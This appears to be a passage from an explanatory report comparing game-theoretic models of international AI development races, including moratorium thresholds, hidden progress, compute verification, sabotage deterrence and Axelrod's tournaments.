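In another respect, the paper makes its case weaker than it needs to be. It takes a point off for danger when both states race but not when one races alone, although a state that races alone can also lose control of its AI. Taking one more point off racing alone would make it worth 2, less than the 3 for mutual restraint, and the game would be a trust dilemma even without the extra benefits of cooperation.

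Racing remains the best reply to a rival that is certain to race, because in every row a mutual race is worth at least 1 and holding back alone is worth 0. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a state should do against such a rival, because they think that no rival is certain to race and that a state's restraint makes its rival less likely to race. They mention that human extinction could be much worse than domination by a rival, but leave this out of their payoffs. If a state ranked a mutual race below holding back alone, it would hold back even against a rival that was certain to race.

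Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum claim only that the order of their payoffs is right, so their table can't show how much trust a state needs. With the numbers in the last row, a state should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than one-third likely to do the same. If mutual restraint were worth 3.1 instead of 5, the order would not change, but the required likelihood would rise to 91%. A trust dilemma in which each side must be 91% sure that the other will hold back may end in a race almost as often as a prisoner's dilemma.

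Katzke and Futerman derive the same game from the dangers of war, loss of control and dictatorship at home. These dangers make mutual restraint better than racing, so a state races only if it expects others to race.

This conclusion also depends on what states want. Katzke and Futerman assume that states care mainly about survival and security, and would race only to stop someone else from dominating them. A government that wanted to dominate others might accept the dangers and rank racing alone above mutual restraint, which would turn the game back into a prisoner's dilemma. One such government is enough to make a race the only stable outcome, because the other state's best reply to a rival that is certain to race is to race as well.

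### The moratorium model

Roussel and colleagues try to calculate how bad a catastrophe would have to be before a state held back, which a table of payoffs does not show. Their model has two states, a frontrunner and a laggard, and each chooses either to race or to pause under a moratorium.

The capability gap, Δ, is the frontrunner's lead in areas such as computing power and research. The winner's advantage, *W*, runs from 0, where the loser shares fully in the benefits, to 1, where the winner takes everything. *C* is the cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, which both states suffer no matter which one causes it. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 1 − *W*, and a catastrophe is worth −*C*. In this model, *C* can be far larger than anything a state could win, whereas Armstrong and colleagues treat a disaster as no worse than defeat by a hated rival.

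The last quantity is technological uncertainty, σ. Roussel and colleagues describe it as uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence. In their formula, however, somebody always wins, so σ really measures how uncertain the winner is. If both states make the same choice, the frontrunner wins with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−Δ/σ))

This is Emery-Xu and colleagues' formula with 1/σ in place of *m*.

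A state that pauses has a safety level of 1, meaning no risk of catastrophe if it wins. A state that races has a safety level of 0.85, meaning a 15% risk. The model has only these two levels, on the assumption that governments choose between broad policies and do not fine-tune their safety. Racing against a rival that pauses adds 0.15 to the racer's effective lead. If both states pause, one of them still gets superintelligence eventually, with no risk of catastrophe.

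Take two equally capable states with *W* = 1 and σ = 0.1. If one pauses, the other has a 50% chance of a safe win and no risk of catastrophe if it also pauses. If it races instead, it wins 82% of the time, with a 69.5% chance of a safe win and a 12.3% risk of catastrophe. Pausing therefore gives up 19.5 percentage points of safe victory to avoid 12.3 points of risk, which is worthwhile if *C* is above 19.5/12.3, or about 1.6.

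Pausing is much less attractive if the rival races. If the state also races, it has a 42.5% chance of a safe win and faces a 15% risk of catastrophe. If it pauses, it wins only 18.2% of the time, and the risk falls only to 12.3%, since the reckless rival usually wins. Pausing therefore lowers its chance of a safe win by 24.3 percentage points and the risk of catastrophe by about 2.7, so it is worthwhile only if *C* is above roughly 8.9.

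These thresholds divide the possibilities into what Roussel and colleagues call four worlds. In Preemption, a mutual race is the only stable outcome. In Trust, a mutual race and a mutual pause are both stable. In Subversion, the frontrunner pauses out of fear of catastrophe while the laggard races to overtake it. In Safe Harmony, both states pause. The formulas give these ranges of *C* for each world when *W* = 1 and σ = 0.1:

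| Capability gap | Preemption | Trust | Subversion | Safe Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | Below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | None | Above 8.9 |
| **0.1** | Below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | None | Above 4.3 |
| **0.2** | Below 1.4 | None | 1.4 to 3.6 | Above 3.6 |

Roussel and colleagues say that Preemption is most common when the states are close to parity. The formulas show that it is more common with a small gap than with none, because the laggard has more to gain by cutting corners. With a larger gap, the frontrunner can pause regardless of what the laggard does. This argument for a lead resembles Aschenbrenner's, but it works only if the frontrunner fears catastrophe enough to use its lead for safety. The laggard can also still win in Subversion, and its AI is the dangerous one.

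A laggard may not behave this way. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models when states use risky technology. In its model, a laggard that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, does not use it unless it catches up.

A smaller prize or a less predictable race favours restraint. For equal states, lowering *W* from 1 to 0.7 reduces the first threshold from 1.6 to 0.8 and the second from 8.9 to 5.9. Raising σ from 0.1 to 0.2 instead reduces them to 0.8 and 2.2, because cutting corners then improves a state's chances less. A state can therefore make restraint more attractive to its rival by promising to share the benefits of winning, if the rival believes the promise.

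The seemingly generous assumption that a paused project is perfectly safe affects the result only modestly. If pausing left a 5% risk and slowed a project correspondingly less, the threshold for a mutual pause between equal states would rise from 1.6 to about 2.

*C* is harder to estimate. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see it as high, and point to open letters, opinion polls, the Bletchley Declaration that 28 countries signed in 2023, and the safety institutes that followed. This evidence shows that people were more worried, but not that any government valued avoiding a catastrophe at 1.6 times the prize, let alone 8.9 times. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence.

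### The suicide region

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches almost the opposite conclusion. Two states can deploy AGI, and the first to do so is the leader. Deployment costs the leader *I*. The AGI is safe with probability π, in which case it is worth *V*, and the follower receives a share *S* of that value. If it is unsafe, each state suffers a loss of *D*. Their expected payoffs are:

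Leader: (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

Follower: *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*

A state prefers leading to following if the first payoff is larger than the second. The term (1 − π)*D* appears in both, so it cancels out, leaving

(1 − 2*S*)π*V* > *I*

The size of the catastrophe no longer affects the decision. A state deploys once the prize is large enough to repay its investment, even if its expected payoff is negative. Tan calls the range of prizes for which this happens the "suicide region".

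As an invented example, suppose the AGI is 85% likely to be safe, the investment is 10, a catastrophe costs each state 1,000, and the leader takes the whole prize. A state then prefers to lead if the prize is worth more than about 12, but its expected payoff is positive only if the prize is worth more than 188. Between those values, it deploys at an expected loss because it would lose even more by letting its rival go first. If the catastrophe cost 10,000, a state would still prefer to lead above 12, but its expected payoff would be positive only above 1,776. The suicide region grows with the cost of catastrophe because a higher cost raises the prize needed for a positive expected payoff without changing the prize at which a state prefers to lead.

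The size of the catastrophe cancels out, but its probability still affects the choice between leading and following. If the AGI were only 10% likely to be safe, the prize would have to be worth 100 before leading was better than following, because disaster would usually keep the state from enjoying it.

Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. A state that refrains from a nuclear first strike normally survives, so a more destructive war gives it more reason to hold back. In Tan's AI race, the state that waits is destroyed along with the state that deploys.

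The result becomes more extreme if each state believes that its own AI would be safer than its rival's. Each then sees leading as a way to reduce the risk of catastrophe, an added incentive that Tan calls the "saviour premium". If a state thinks its own AGI is 90% likely to be safe and its rival's only 80%, then with the same costs it will deploy even if the prize is worth nothing. Greater fear of catastrophe makes such a state race harder. Both states may believe that their own AI is safer, but at least one of them must be wrong.

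The first of Tan's two remedies is to make each state post capital before deployment and forfeit it if it deploys AGI without an independent safety certificate. To align each state's incentives with the states' joint interest, the penalty would have to be 2*D*, because the catastrophe hits both. Tan admits that nobody could post that much, but argues that a smaller sum would still help.

The other remedy is to share the prize. In the invented example, the follower would need about 48% of it, and the required share approaches half as the catastrophe gets worse. A token share of AI's benefits would do little in this model. Either remedy would also need an authority to enforce it, so the paper's solution to a race that no state can safely leave still depends on cooperation.

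### Why the two models disagree

The disagreement comes down to whether holding back lowers the total risk of catastrophe. In both models, a state should hold back if

cost of catastrophe × reduction in risk > what it gives up by not racing

In Roussel and colleagues' model, the risk depends on the winner's safety level. When two states are equal and one pauses, the other reduces the risk by 12.3 percentage points if it pauses instead of racing. If the first state races, the reduction is 2.7 points. In either case, a large enough *C* outweighs any loss from not racing.

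Tan explicitly assumes in the basic model that a player's decision to wait "has no impact on the likelihood of global catastrophe". If one state waits, the other deploys at the same moment with the same probability of safety, so waiting changes only who gets the prize. A larger catastrophe therefore gives neither state more reason to wait.

Changing that one assumption reverses the result. Suppose the state's AGI would be 85% likely to be safe, but the rival's would be 90% likely to be safe if the state waits, perhaps because the rival feels less pressure and spends longer on testing. The catastrophe terms no longer cancel, and the prize must be worth about 71 instead of 12 before the state prefers to lead. A worse catastrophe now deters the state: if the loss from a catastrophe is 10,000 instead of 1,000, the prize must be worth 600. The same calculation produces the saviour premium when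 the state's AGI is the safer one.

Roussel and colleagues' model can likewise come close to Tan's result. If racing carries a 50% risk instead of 15%, a mutual pause between equal states is stable even if *C* is zero. But a state facing a racer should pause only if *C* is above about 73. More reckless states are also faster in this model, so a state that pauses alone almost never wins, and its pause barely lowers the risk. Greater pessimism about alignment can therefore make trust more valuable without making it wise to pause alone.

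Two RAND reports are closer to Roussel and colleagues' work. According to Tan's summary, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon) finds that mutual restraint becomes stable when the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of being first. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) finds that adding cumulative existential and systemic risks to a model could create the conditions for cooperation.

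Tan attributes the difference to timing. Abraham and colleagues model a choice made before the race begins, while his model starts once the race is under way. That is partly right, but what matters is how the rival would respond. A race already under way can still slow down if one side holds back. One reason to expect this is the *AI 2040* team's suggestion that Chinese developers copy American models. Tan's assumption is more realistic if the rival has its own route to AGI and will deploy as soon as it can.

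The models also differ on the effect of a serious but survivable AI accident. In Roussel and colleagues' model, such an accident would encourage a moratorium if it convinced governments that *C* was high. Tan predicts that an accident would not slow the race by itself, and might speed it up if each state blamed the accident on other people's carelessness. He allows that it could slow the race indirectly by persuading governments to impose liability or share the prize.

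### When each model favours restraint

| Model | Conditions that favour restraint |
|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Little enmity, usually few teams, and a race in which capability matters much more than cutting corners |
| Emery-Xu and colleagues | A race in which luck matters, and in which the loser has little effect on safety; public knowledge of capabilities helps unless the race is highly decisive |
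| Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum | Mutual restraint is worth more than racing alone, and each state thinks the other likely enough to hold back |
| Katzke and Futerman | States mainly want to survive, understand the dangers of a race, and can trust or verify each other's restraint |
| Roussel and colleagues | Catastrophe is costly compared with the prize, the winner's advantage is limited, and the winner is hard to predict |
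| Tan | The leader faces a large private penalty for unsafe deployment, or the follower receives nearly half the prize |

These models can identify the assumptions behind a claim about racing, but they can't establish whether those assumptions are true, because nobody has measured most of the quantities involved. For example, anyone who says that a moratorium can never serve a state's interests has to reject one of Roussel and colleagues' assumptions or argue that *C* is low. Anyone who says that fear of extinction will stop the race has to explain why one state's restraint would make extinction less likely.

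Roussel and colleagues give both states the same value of *C*, but governments may disagree about it. Suppose one of two equal states puts *C* at 1 and the other at 5, with *W* and σ at their original values. The first races whatever the other does, because 1 is below 1.6. The second would pause if the first did, but it won't pause alone because 5 is below 8.9, so it races too. Persuading only one government of the danger is therefore not enough to stop it racing, unless it becomes worried enough to pause alone.

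A model with two states also leaves out companies, allies and later entrants. Roussel and colleagues expect that extra players would make a moratorium harder to sustain. They also treat each state as a single decision-maker, although an American president facing an election may care more about the next four years than about the country's long-run interests. In some circumstances, a third option, such as continuing development with more attention to safety, might be better than racing or pausing, and many of the plans governments are considering are of this kind.

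The race in Roussel and colleagues' model ends when someone wins. If the winner's AI is safe, everyone is safe, and the loser never builds an unsafe one. In reality the loser might carry on, and the winner would then have to stop the loser, help it build safely or defend against whatever it built. Emery-Xu and colleagues' result about the loser's influence suggests that a race would be more dangerous if the loser could carry on.

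None of the formulas has a separate term for sabotage or a preventive attack, even though Katzke and Futerman consider war one of the main dangers of racing. A state that expected an attack might give up its lead, or it might hide its project, which would make agreement harder. One-shot models also leave out what states learn from each other's behaviour over time, and whether they detect cheating soon enough to respond.

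## Restraint over time: monitoring, retaliation and hidden progress

If a company can monitor its rivals, it can slow down for a month, see whether they follow, and speed up again if they do not. A rival that keeps racing then loses the benefit of the first company's restraint, which may be reason enough for it to slow down too. This kind of conditional cooperation depends on how soon each company finds out what the others are doing.

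The economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh begin *Racing to Ruin* (2026) with an exchange at the World Economic Forum that January. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too, and he answered, "I think so." Amodei agreed, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Fudenberg and Koh have since built two models of why such an agreement is hard to reach and what might make it easier.

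### A race with adjustable speeds

The later model, from Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), has two firms that each choose a development speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing) and can change it at any time. A firm's capability is the sum of its past progress. Alignment research and society's preparations advance at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1, and their progress sets a safety threshold.

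There is no risk of disaster while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster can happen at any time, and the yearly rate of disaster, called the hazard, stays the same or rises as the firm moves further past the threshold. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. A pause does not remove the danger immediately, because capabilities above the threshold remain dangerous until safety catches up.

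A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more if they advance together. They discount future profits at a yearly rate *r*.

Suppose the firms are level with each other, exactly at the threshold. If both pace, they advance at speed *g* with no risk, and their profits grow by *g*(α − β) a year. For each unit of current yearly profit, this future is worth

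1 / (*r* − *g*(α − β))

If both race, their profits grow faster, by α − β a year, but they may lose everything. The race is worth

1 / (*r* − (α − β) + λ)

Here λ is the effective hazard, the constant hazard that would make the race worth as much as it actually is, given that the true hazard may rise along the way. Pacing is worth more when

λ > (1 − *g*)(α − β)

With *g* = 0.5, α = 0.3 and β = 0.1, the cutoff is 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.10 a year. If *r* is 0.25, pacing is worth 6.7 times current yearly profit. Racing is worth 7.7 times that profit if the hazard is 0.08, and 5.9 times if it is 0.12.

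A hazard of 0.10 means roughly a 10% chance of disaster each year and a 63% chance over ten years. Firms facing slightly less than that would still rather race, because a disaster in the model means only lost profit to them. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would pace more readily if they also cared about the harm to everyone else. The cutoff therefore predicts what selfish firms would do and is not a level of risk that anyone should accept.

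### Preferring to pace and actually pacing

The calculation above compares two futures that the firms would have to choose together, but pacing is an equilibrium only if neither firm would gain by breaking away on its own, given how the other would respond. Mutual restraint does not meet this condition in a prisoner's dilemma.

In this model, the two questions have the same answer as long as each firm can always see the other's capability. If one firm speeds up, the other can respond at once, so the first never builds a lead and gets only the payoff from a mutual race. Speeding up therefore benefits it only if both firms already preferred a race to restraint.

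Even when pacing is an equilibrium, the firms may still end up racing, because a race can be an equilibrium too, as in a trust dilemma. Fudenberg and Koh find three regions:

| Effective hazard | With the figures above | Which strategies are equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| **Below (1 − *g*)(α − β)** | Below 0.10 | Only racing |
| **Between the cutoffs** | 0.10 to 0.15 | Racing and pacing |
| **Above (1 − *g*)α** | Above 0.15 | Only pacing |

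The upper cutoff is based on the case of a firm slightly ahead of a rival that always races. If the leader slows to the speed of safety, it gives up (1 − *g*)α of profit growth and avoids the hazard until its rival catches up. Above 0.15, slowing down is worthwhile even though the rival will keep racing. The other cutoff is lower because when both firms slow down, each also benefits from its rival's slower progress.

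Faster safety research lowers both cutoffs. Raising *g* from 0.5 to 0.75 halves them, to 0.05 and 0.075, so spending on safety makes restraint easier to sustain as well as directly reducing the danger. A more dangerous technology also favours pacing, as does patience if the hazard rises during a race, because patient firms give more weight to the worst years. But when the hazard rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold, a race can remain an equilibrium even if safety advances almost as fast as the firms can advance.

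Pacing can also come too late. If capabilities are already well above the threshold, the firms may expect to lose more than they gain by waiting. With a discount rate of 0.25 and a constant hazard of 0.12, the formulas imply that two equally capable firms would pause for at most about seven months. If safety needed longer than that to catch up, both would race.

The most serious weakness is that nobody knows where the real threshold is. Two firms could match each other's speed and both be above it, and even perfect monitoring of each other's capabilities would not reveal the mistake. The model also assumes that safety advances at the same speed whatever the firms do. If alignment researchers learn mainly from more capable systems, *g* would fall when the firms slow down, which would raise both cutoffs.

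Cooperation between firms does not always lead to safety. Fudenberg and Koh show that under some conditions both firms can earn more by taking turns at risky development than by pacing.

### Hidden progress

AI companies usually have more capable systems in their laboratories than the public has seen. Fudenberg and Koh model this as a lag of *L* years between developing a capability and deploying it. A rival sees only what a firm has deployed, so a firm can race for *L* years before its rivals notice, and by then it has a lead of (1 − *g*)*L*. With a lag of one year and the figures above, the cheating firm's profits are about 5% higher than in a race that started level, and the advantage lasts as long as the race does.

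The formula gives the longest lag at which pacing can survive. These figures assume a discount rate of 0.25 and a constant hazard above the threshold.

| Hazard per year | Longest lag at which pacing is an equilibrium |
|---|---|
| **0.10** | None |
| **0.105** | 8 months |
| **0.11** | 17 months |
| **0.12** | 3.2 years |
| **0.14** | 9.8 years |
| **0.15 or more** | Any |

At a hazard of 0.105, both firms would be better off pacing, but neither can rely on the other to do so if firms can hide their progress for a year. At 0.12, a year of hidden progress doesn't stop them from relying on each other. Secrecy therefore matters most when the firms only slightly prefer pacing. At 0.15 and above, a firm would keep to the safe speed even if it thought its rival might be cheating.

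When progress is hidden, both firms racing is also an equilibrium at every level of hazard, although Fudenberg and Koh use a less demanding test here than they do for the three regions. If two firms are level and one is certain to race, the other cannot reduce the risk by slowing down. Tan's model produces a race for much the same reason.

Firms can therefore benefit from revealing their internal progress before deployment. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an outside evaluator such as METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, could work inside a company and report on its unreleased models. Without such an evaluator, rivals discover cheating only after the company has built a lead they may never close.

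The earlier model, in *Racing to Ruin*, is about detecting restraint. A firm that stops cannot start again, and its rival learns that it has stopped after a random delay. If the average delay is too long, no firm wants to stop first, because its rival would race on for too long before following. Perpetual racing is then an equilibrium, and it is certain to end in disaster. With the same profit figures and discount rate but a hazard of 0.4 a year, this happens if the average delay exceeds about 32 months. The threshold is higher for a more dangerous technology, because the firms gain more from ending the race.

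Faster news can also do harm if the firms barely trust each other and each fears that the other may be unwilling ever to stop. If they agree to stop on the same day, fast news tempts each to keep going until it has seen the other stop. Alternatively, one firm could stop first and hope the other follows, and fast news makes this safer.

In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, each firm gives its rival only an 8% chance of being willing to stop at all. Stopping together can work if news takes more than about 2.3 units of time to arrive, and stopping first is worthwhile if it takes less than about 0.6. Between those two delays, every equilibrium is a race to disaster. A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore make things worse by shortening the delay into this range, but only when trust is very low. In this example, the range disappears once the chance that a rival is willing to stop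 is above about 12%.

### What inspectors would have to check

The firms in these models eventually see each other's capabilities, but real inspectors would mostly have to infer them from computing power. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, examines how inspectors could locate AI chips, check that known chips are not training a large model, and confirm that safety test results are genuine. Scher and Thiergart use limits on computing power as a proxy for safety because researchers do not yet understand AI safety well enough to write a better rule.

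*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the inspectors' job by how a state could cheat. The state could lie about what it did in a declared data centre, or report a forbidden activity truthfully and hope nobody recognises it. It could also do undeclared work in a known data centre, or build a secret one.

A sensible cheat would choose the method inspectors are least likely to detect. If inspectors would catch the first three methods 95% of the time but find a secret data centre only 40% of the time, the whole system would catch this cheat only about 40% of the time, and spending more on detecting the first three would hardly help.

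Baker and colleagues propose six ways of checking, each of which might eventually be enough by itself. Chips could have built-in security features that record what they do. Separate devices could read the data passing between chips, or measure physical signs such as power use. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and intelligence agencies.

Governments could start using the people-based methods soon, but nobody knows how well they would work against a small, loyal group of conspirators. In 2025, Baker and colleagues expected that cheats could get around the technical methods until engineers made substantial progress.

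There has been some progress since. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) tests whether a power meter outside the chips can reveal hidden training in a data centre that claims only to be running finished models for users. It can, at least for synchronous training, in which the chips work in step. The best evasion method the researchers found escaped detection in about one run in seven after a day, and it needed 93% more computing power to train an equally good model.

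Inspectors can use power meters only in buildings they have found. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) reports that public information links 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips produced to the companies that own them. Investigators could probably trace most of the rest, but about a million might remain unaccounted for. That number is a rough upper limit on the size of the largest secret cluster, and even 100,000 high-end chips would be difficult to conceal in one place. A million chips is about 5% of the total, more than three times the share that Alexander expects inspectors to miss under Plan A. The two estimates are not directly comparable, because Plan A would give inspectors powers and records that outsiders lack.

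Small projects are another gap in monitoring. Baker and colleagues cover activities that use thousands of chips for months, but once someone has trained a dangerous model, running it may take far fewer.

When verification fails, the failure usually goes unnoticed, because an inspector who finds nothing cannot easily tell whether a state is complying or hiding its project well. Inspectors will also find ambiguous evidence, such as an unexplained rise in power use. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors respond in stages, first asking for an explanation, then investigating, and finally demanding a temporary shutdown or imposing partial penalties. This makes a false alarm less likely to end an agreement, but it gives a state that is cheating more time.

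### Breakout time and detection time

An agreement is safe from breakout if the other parties can discover cheating and respond before the cheater gains a lead they cannot reverse. Suppose a secret project would take 12 months to gain such a lead, and the other parties need five months to respond once they discover it. Inspectors then have seven months to find the project. If they have a 20% chance of finding it each month, they have a 79% chance of finding it in time (1 − 0.8⁷).

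Now suppose that better algorithms halve the computing power the cheat needs, so that it can break out in six months. Inspectors then have only one month to catch it in time for the others to respond, and their chance of doing so falls to 20%, even though they are as skilled as before. Doubling the cheat's hidden chips would have much the same effect. If the others could respond in two months, the chance would rise to 59%, so governments have good reason to agree on a response in advance.

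Evasion can also slow a cheat down. If the cheat needed 93% more computing power to hide its training from power meters, the original 12 months would become about 23.

Baker and colleagues expect cheating to become easier as factories produce more and better chips and algorithms improve. If they are right, the members of an agreement would have to keep recalculating the breakout time. They doubt that inspections could block a capability indefinitely, and see verification as a way to gain time to understand new capabilities and build defences before those capabilities spread. If defenders needed longer, governments could restrict chip production and perhaps large experiments with algorithms, at considerable cost.

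Katzke and Futerman argue that verification can be far from perfect and still suffice, because in a trust dilemma inspectors need only give both sides enough confidence to keep cooperating.

This argument assumes that a state gains nothing by cheating a partner that complies. Hidden progress can make this false, as the table of lags shows. If a secret lead is valuable enough, a state may cheat even when it is sure its rival is complying, so inspectors have to catch it in time.

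### The cost of being inspected

Arms races are expensive, yet states seldom agree to end them. In 2020, the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman blamed the inspections that such agreements require. As Katzke and Futerman explain, inspectors must see enough to confirm that a state is complying, but what they see may also help an enemy attack it. If any inspection thorough enough to reassure the rival would also endanger the inspected state, the two cannot agree on inspections, and they continue the arms race even though both would prefer to stop.

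An inspector who checked what every AI chip in a data centre was doing might learn which chips supported the armed forces, how the country's best models worked, and where a missile would do the most damage.

Vaynman and Tristan Volpe later identified two features of a technology that make the problem worse. Its military and civilian uses can be hard to tell apart, so inspectors must look closely, and it can be used throughout the economy and the armed forces, so close inspection exposes a lot. AI in general has both features, and Katzke and Futerman do not expect arms control to work for it.

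They are more hopeful about a treaty limited to superintelligence, because the huge data centres needed to build it would stand out and nobody would depend on it yet. States could also build these data centres away from computers that run military AI.

In practice, it may be hard to tell a company training its next commercial model from one working towards superintelligence, and the same data centre can both train models and serve customers.

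Technology might reduce what inspectors have to see. Harack (2026) argues in *AI Verification* that new tools could make agreements credible without exposing the secrets of states or companies. One tool is confidential computing, in which secure hardware runs a program that both sides examined in advance. The program could test a secret model and report only whether the model passed. The UK AI Security Institute has tried confidential safety tests of this kind with Anthropic, but Baker and colleagues think attackers could probably break into existing versions of confidential computing.

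These tools protect the contents of a data centre better than its location. Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. But both had weapons that could survive an attack, whereas a large data centre cannot be moved or easily hidden.

If states find inspection too dangerous, they will probably either refuse to sign an agreement or expel the inspectors. Everyone would notice immediately, and the states could still try another kind of agreement, though the race would continue in the meantime. It would be much worse if an inspection device secretly leaked a state's models to its rival, because the victim might find out only after losing its lead.

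### Restraint through the threat of sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose a form of restraint that does not require a treaty. They argue that no great power would let a rival get far ahead in AI, because the rival might lose control of its system and endanger everyone, or keep control and dominate everyone else. Other states would therefore have reason to disable the project before it was finished. Knowing this, no state would try to build superintelligence alone.

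They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. Barnett and Scher think something like it may arise by default. They describe escalation from cyberattacks and the corruption of a rival's models to the destruction of data centres and chip supply chains. Precedents include Allied sabotage of the German nuclear programme in the Second World War and cyberattacks by the United States and Israel on Iran's nuclear programme.

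The comparison with nuclear deterrence is weaker than the name suggests, because sabotage usually destroys only the offender's project. Suppose a state values success at 100 and a ruined project at −20. It should go ahead unless it thinks its rivals are more than 83% likely to stop it. If being stopped instead meant a nuclear war, valued at −10,000, a 1% chance would be enough to deter it. Sabotage must therefore be very reliable to deter anyone. Even if the rivals were 90% likely to detect a project and 90% likely to disable one they had detected, their chance of stopping it would be only 81%, which is below the 83% needed.

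Detection is especially difficult for MAIM because states would be spying on a project that is trying to hide, with no treaty giving inspectors access. They may see the data centre but miss an advance in algorithms that makes it far more dangerous. A state that protects its models from thieves and terrorists also makes them harder for rivals to watch and sabotage, so good security can weaken the deterrent.

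Another objection is that sabotage may lead to war. The target of a cyberattack might retaliate, or mistake it for the start of a larger attack. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect that a state's attempt to build superintelligence first would lead to extreme escalation, and regard human extinction as the worst foreseeable outcome. If they are right, the threat of sabotage may be less dangerous than the race it prevents. That is a reason to prefer MAIM to a crash programme, but not to a verified agreement, which would give states fewer reasons to attack each other.

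It is also unclear when a state should act. AI capabilities grow in many small steps, and no single step may seem worth a war. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang tie the decision to a large disadvantage in capabilities, so they don't have to name the exact system that would be too dangerous. But states would still have to measure the gap, and Drexler argues that they often cannot. A leading state could advance slowly enough never to provoke an attack, or a nervous rival could attack a project that posed no threat.

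The threat may also stop working as AI improves. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum include carefully designed deterrence among the possible alternatives to racing, but they warn that the standoff could become unstable if states could no longer sabotage each other covertly. For example, the leading state might use its AI to fix the weaknesses that hackers rely on. Its rivals would then have to choose between bombing its data centres and accepting defeat.

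MAIM can therefore fail without warning, if states overlook a project until it has succeeded, or violently, if they attack a project by mistake or the target retaliates. A successful attack does less lasting harm than either failure, but it only delays a state that can rebuild, and that state will probably hide its next project better.

The threat of sabotage may be more useful for enforcing an agreement. If one party cheats, the others can respond by racing too, but that adds to the danger they were trying to avoid. Sabotage would instead slow the cheat, and might work faster than racing. In the example where a cheat needs six months to break out, inspectors would have five months to find the project if another state could disable it within a month of its discovery. That would raise their chance of success from 20% to 67%. But they would have to find the secret data centre itself, since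 knowing that a state is cheating is not enough to know what to sabotage.

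## Experiments, tournaments and simulation exercises

A state that catches its rival cheating must decide how harshly to respond and when to trust it again. Formal models show what a perfectly rational player would do. Researchers have also tested strategies by having computer programs, people and AI models play against each other, and by asking experts to act out an AI race.

### Axelrod's tournaments

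For *Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1980), the political scientist Robert Axelrod held a tournament between 14 computer programs that specialists had written to play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, plus a fifteenth that moved at random. Each program played 200 rounds against every other program and against a copy of itself. In each round, the two programs got 3 points each if both cooperated and 1 each if both defected. If only one defected, it got 5 and the other got nothing. Two programs that always cooperated would therefore score 600 each, and two that always defected would score 200 each.

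Tit for tat, the simplest of the 14 programs, won the first tournament. It cooperates in the first round and then copies its opponent's previous move. It averaged 504 points a match, only four more than the runner-up. Axelrod published the results and invited new entries for a second tournament, which tit for tat also won. *More Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Axelrod, 1980) explains that the 62 entrants could learn from the first tournament. This time chance determined the length of each match, so no program could foresee the last round and safely defect in it.

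Axelrod thought tit for tat succeeded because it was nice (never the first to defect), quick to retaliate, forgiving, and easy for an opponent to understand. It is the simplest form of conditional cooperation. It cannot outscore its opponent in any match, because it defects only after its opponent has. It won the tournament because it and its opponents usually both scored well.

*Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* (Rapoport, Seale and Colman, 2015) reanalysed the scores from the first tournament to see how much the result depended on the rules. Ranking the programs by matches won instead of points put tit for tat last, with no wins, and put the program that had come eleventh on points first. A government that mainly wants to stay ahead of its rival, and does not much care how well either of them does, is in effect counting matches won, so it has little reason to use tit for tat.

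They also changed the format by dividing the 15 programs into three groups of five and having the group winners play in a final. They repeated this for all 756,756 possible divisions. Tit for tat won only 11% of these tournaments, while the programs that had originally come second and sixth won 30% and 25%. Two of the less cooperative programs had largely determined the original ranking of the nice ones. Tit for tat scored 597 against each of these two, but the program that came third scored only 433 and 158.

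Niceness, meaning never defecting first, held up much better than tit for tat when the format changed. The eight nice programs took the top eight places in the original tournament and won 99.7% of the reruns. The evidence is therefore stronger for starting with cooperation than for tit for tat in particular, at least among opponents like these.

A cooperative player can also meet an opponent that exploits its cooperation. In 2012, William Press and Freeman Dyson proved that a player can force an unequal division of the gains on its opponent. With Axelrod's payoffs, one such strategy cooperates with probability 11/13 after both players cooperate, 1/2 after it alone cooperates, and 7/26 after it alone defects. It never cooperates after both defect. Over a long match, its average score exceeds 1 by three times as much as its opponent's does, however the opponent plays. Against an opponent that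 always cooperates, it averages 3.73 points a round and the opponent averages 1.91. The opponent cannot do better by changing its own play, so it may accept the unequal split.

Extortion fails against tit for tat, which over a long match ends up with the same score as any opponent. The only equal score possible against this extortionist is 1 each, from permanent mutual defection. The extortionist gets the same result against a copy of itself. A state leading in AI could similarly demand most of the technology's benefits in exchange for restraint. A rival that would accept any deal better than a race might agree, but one that insisted on equal terms would race.

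### Mistakes and forgiveness

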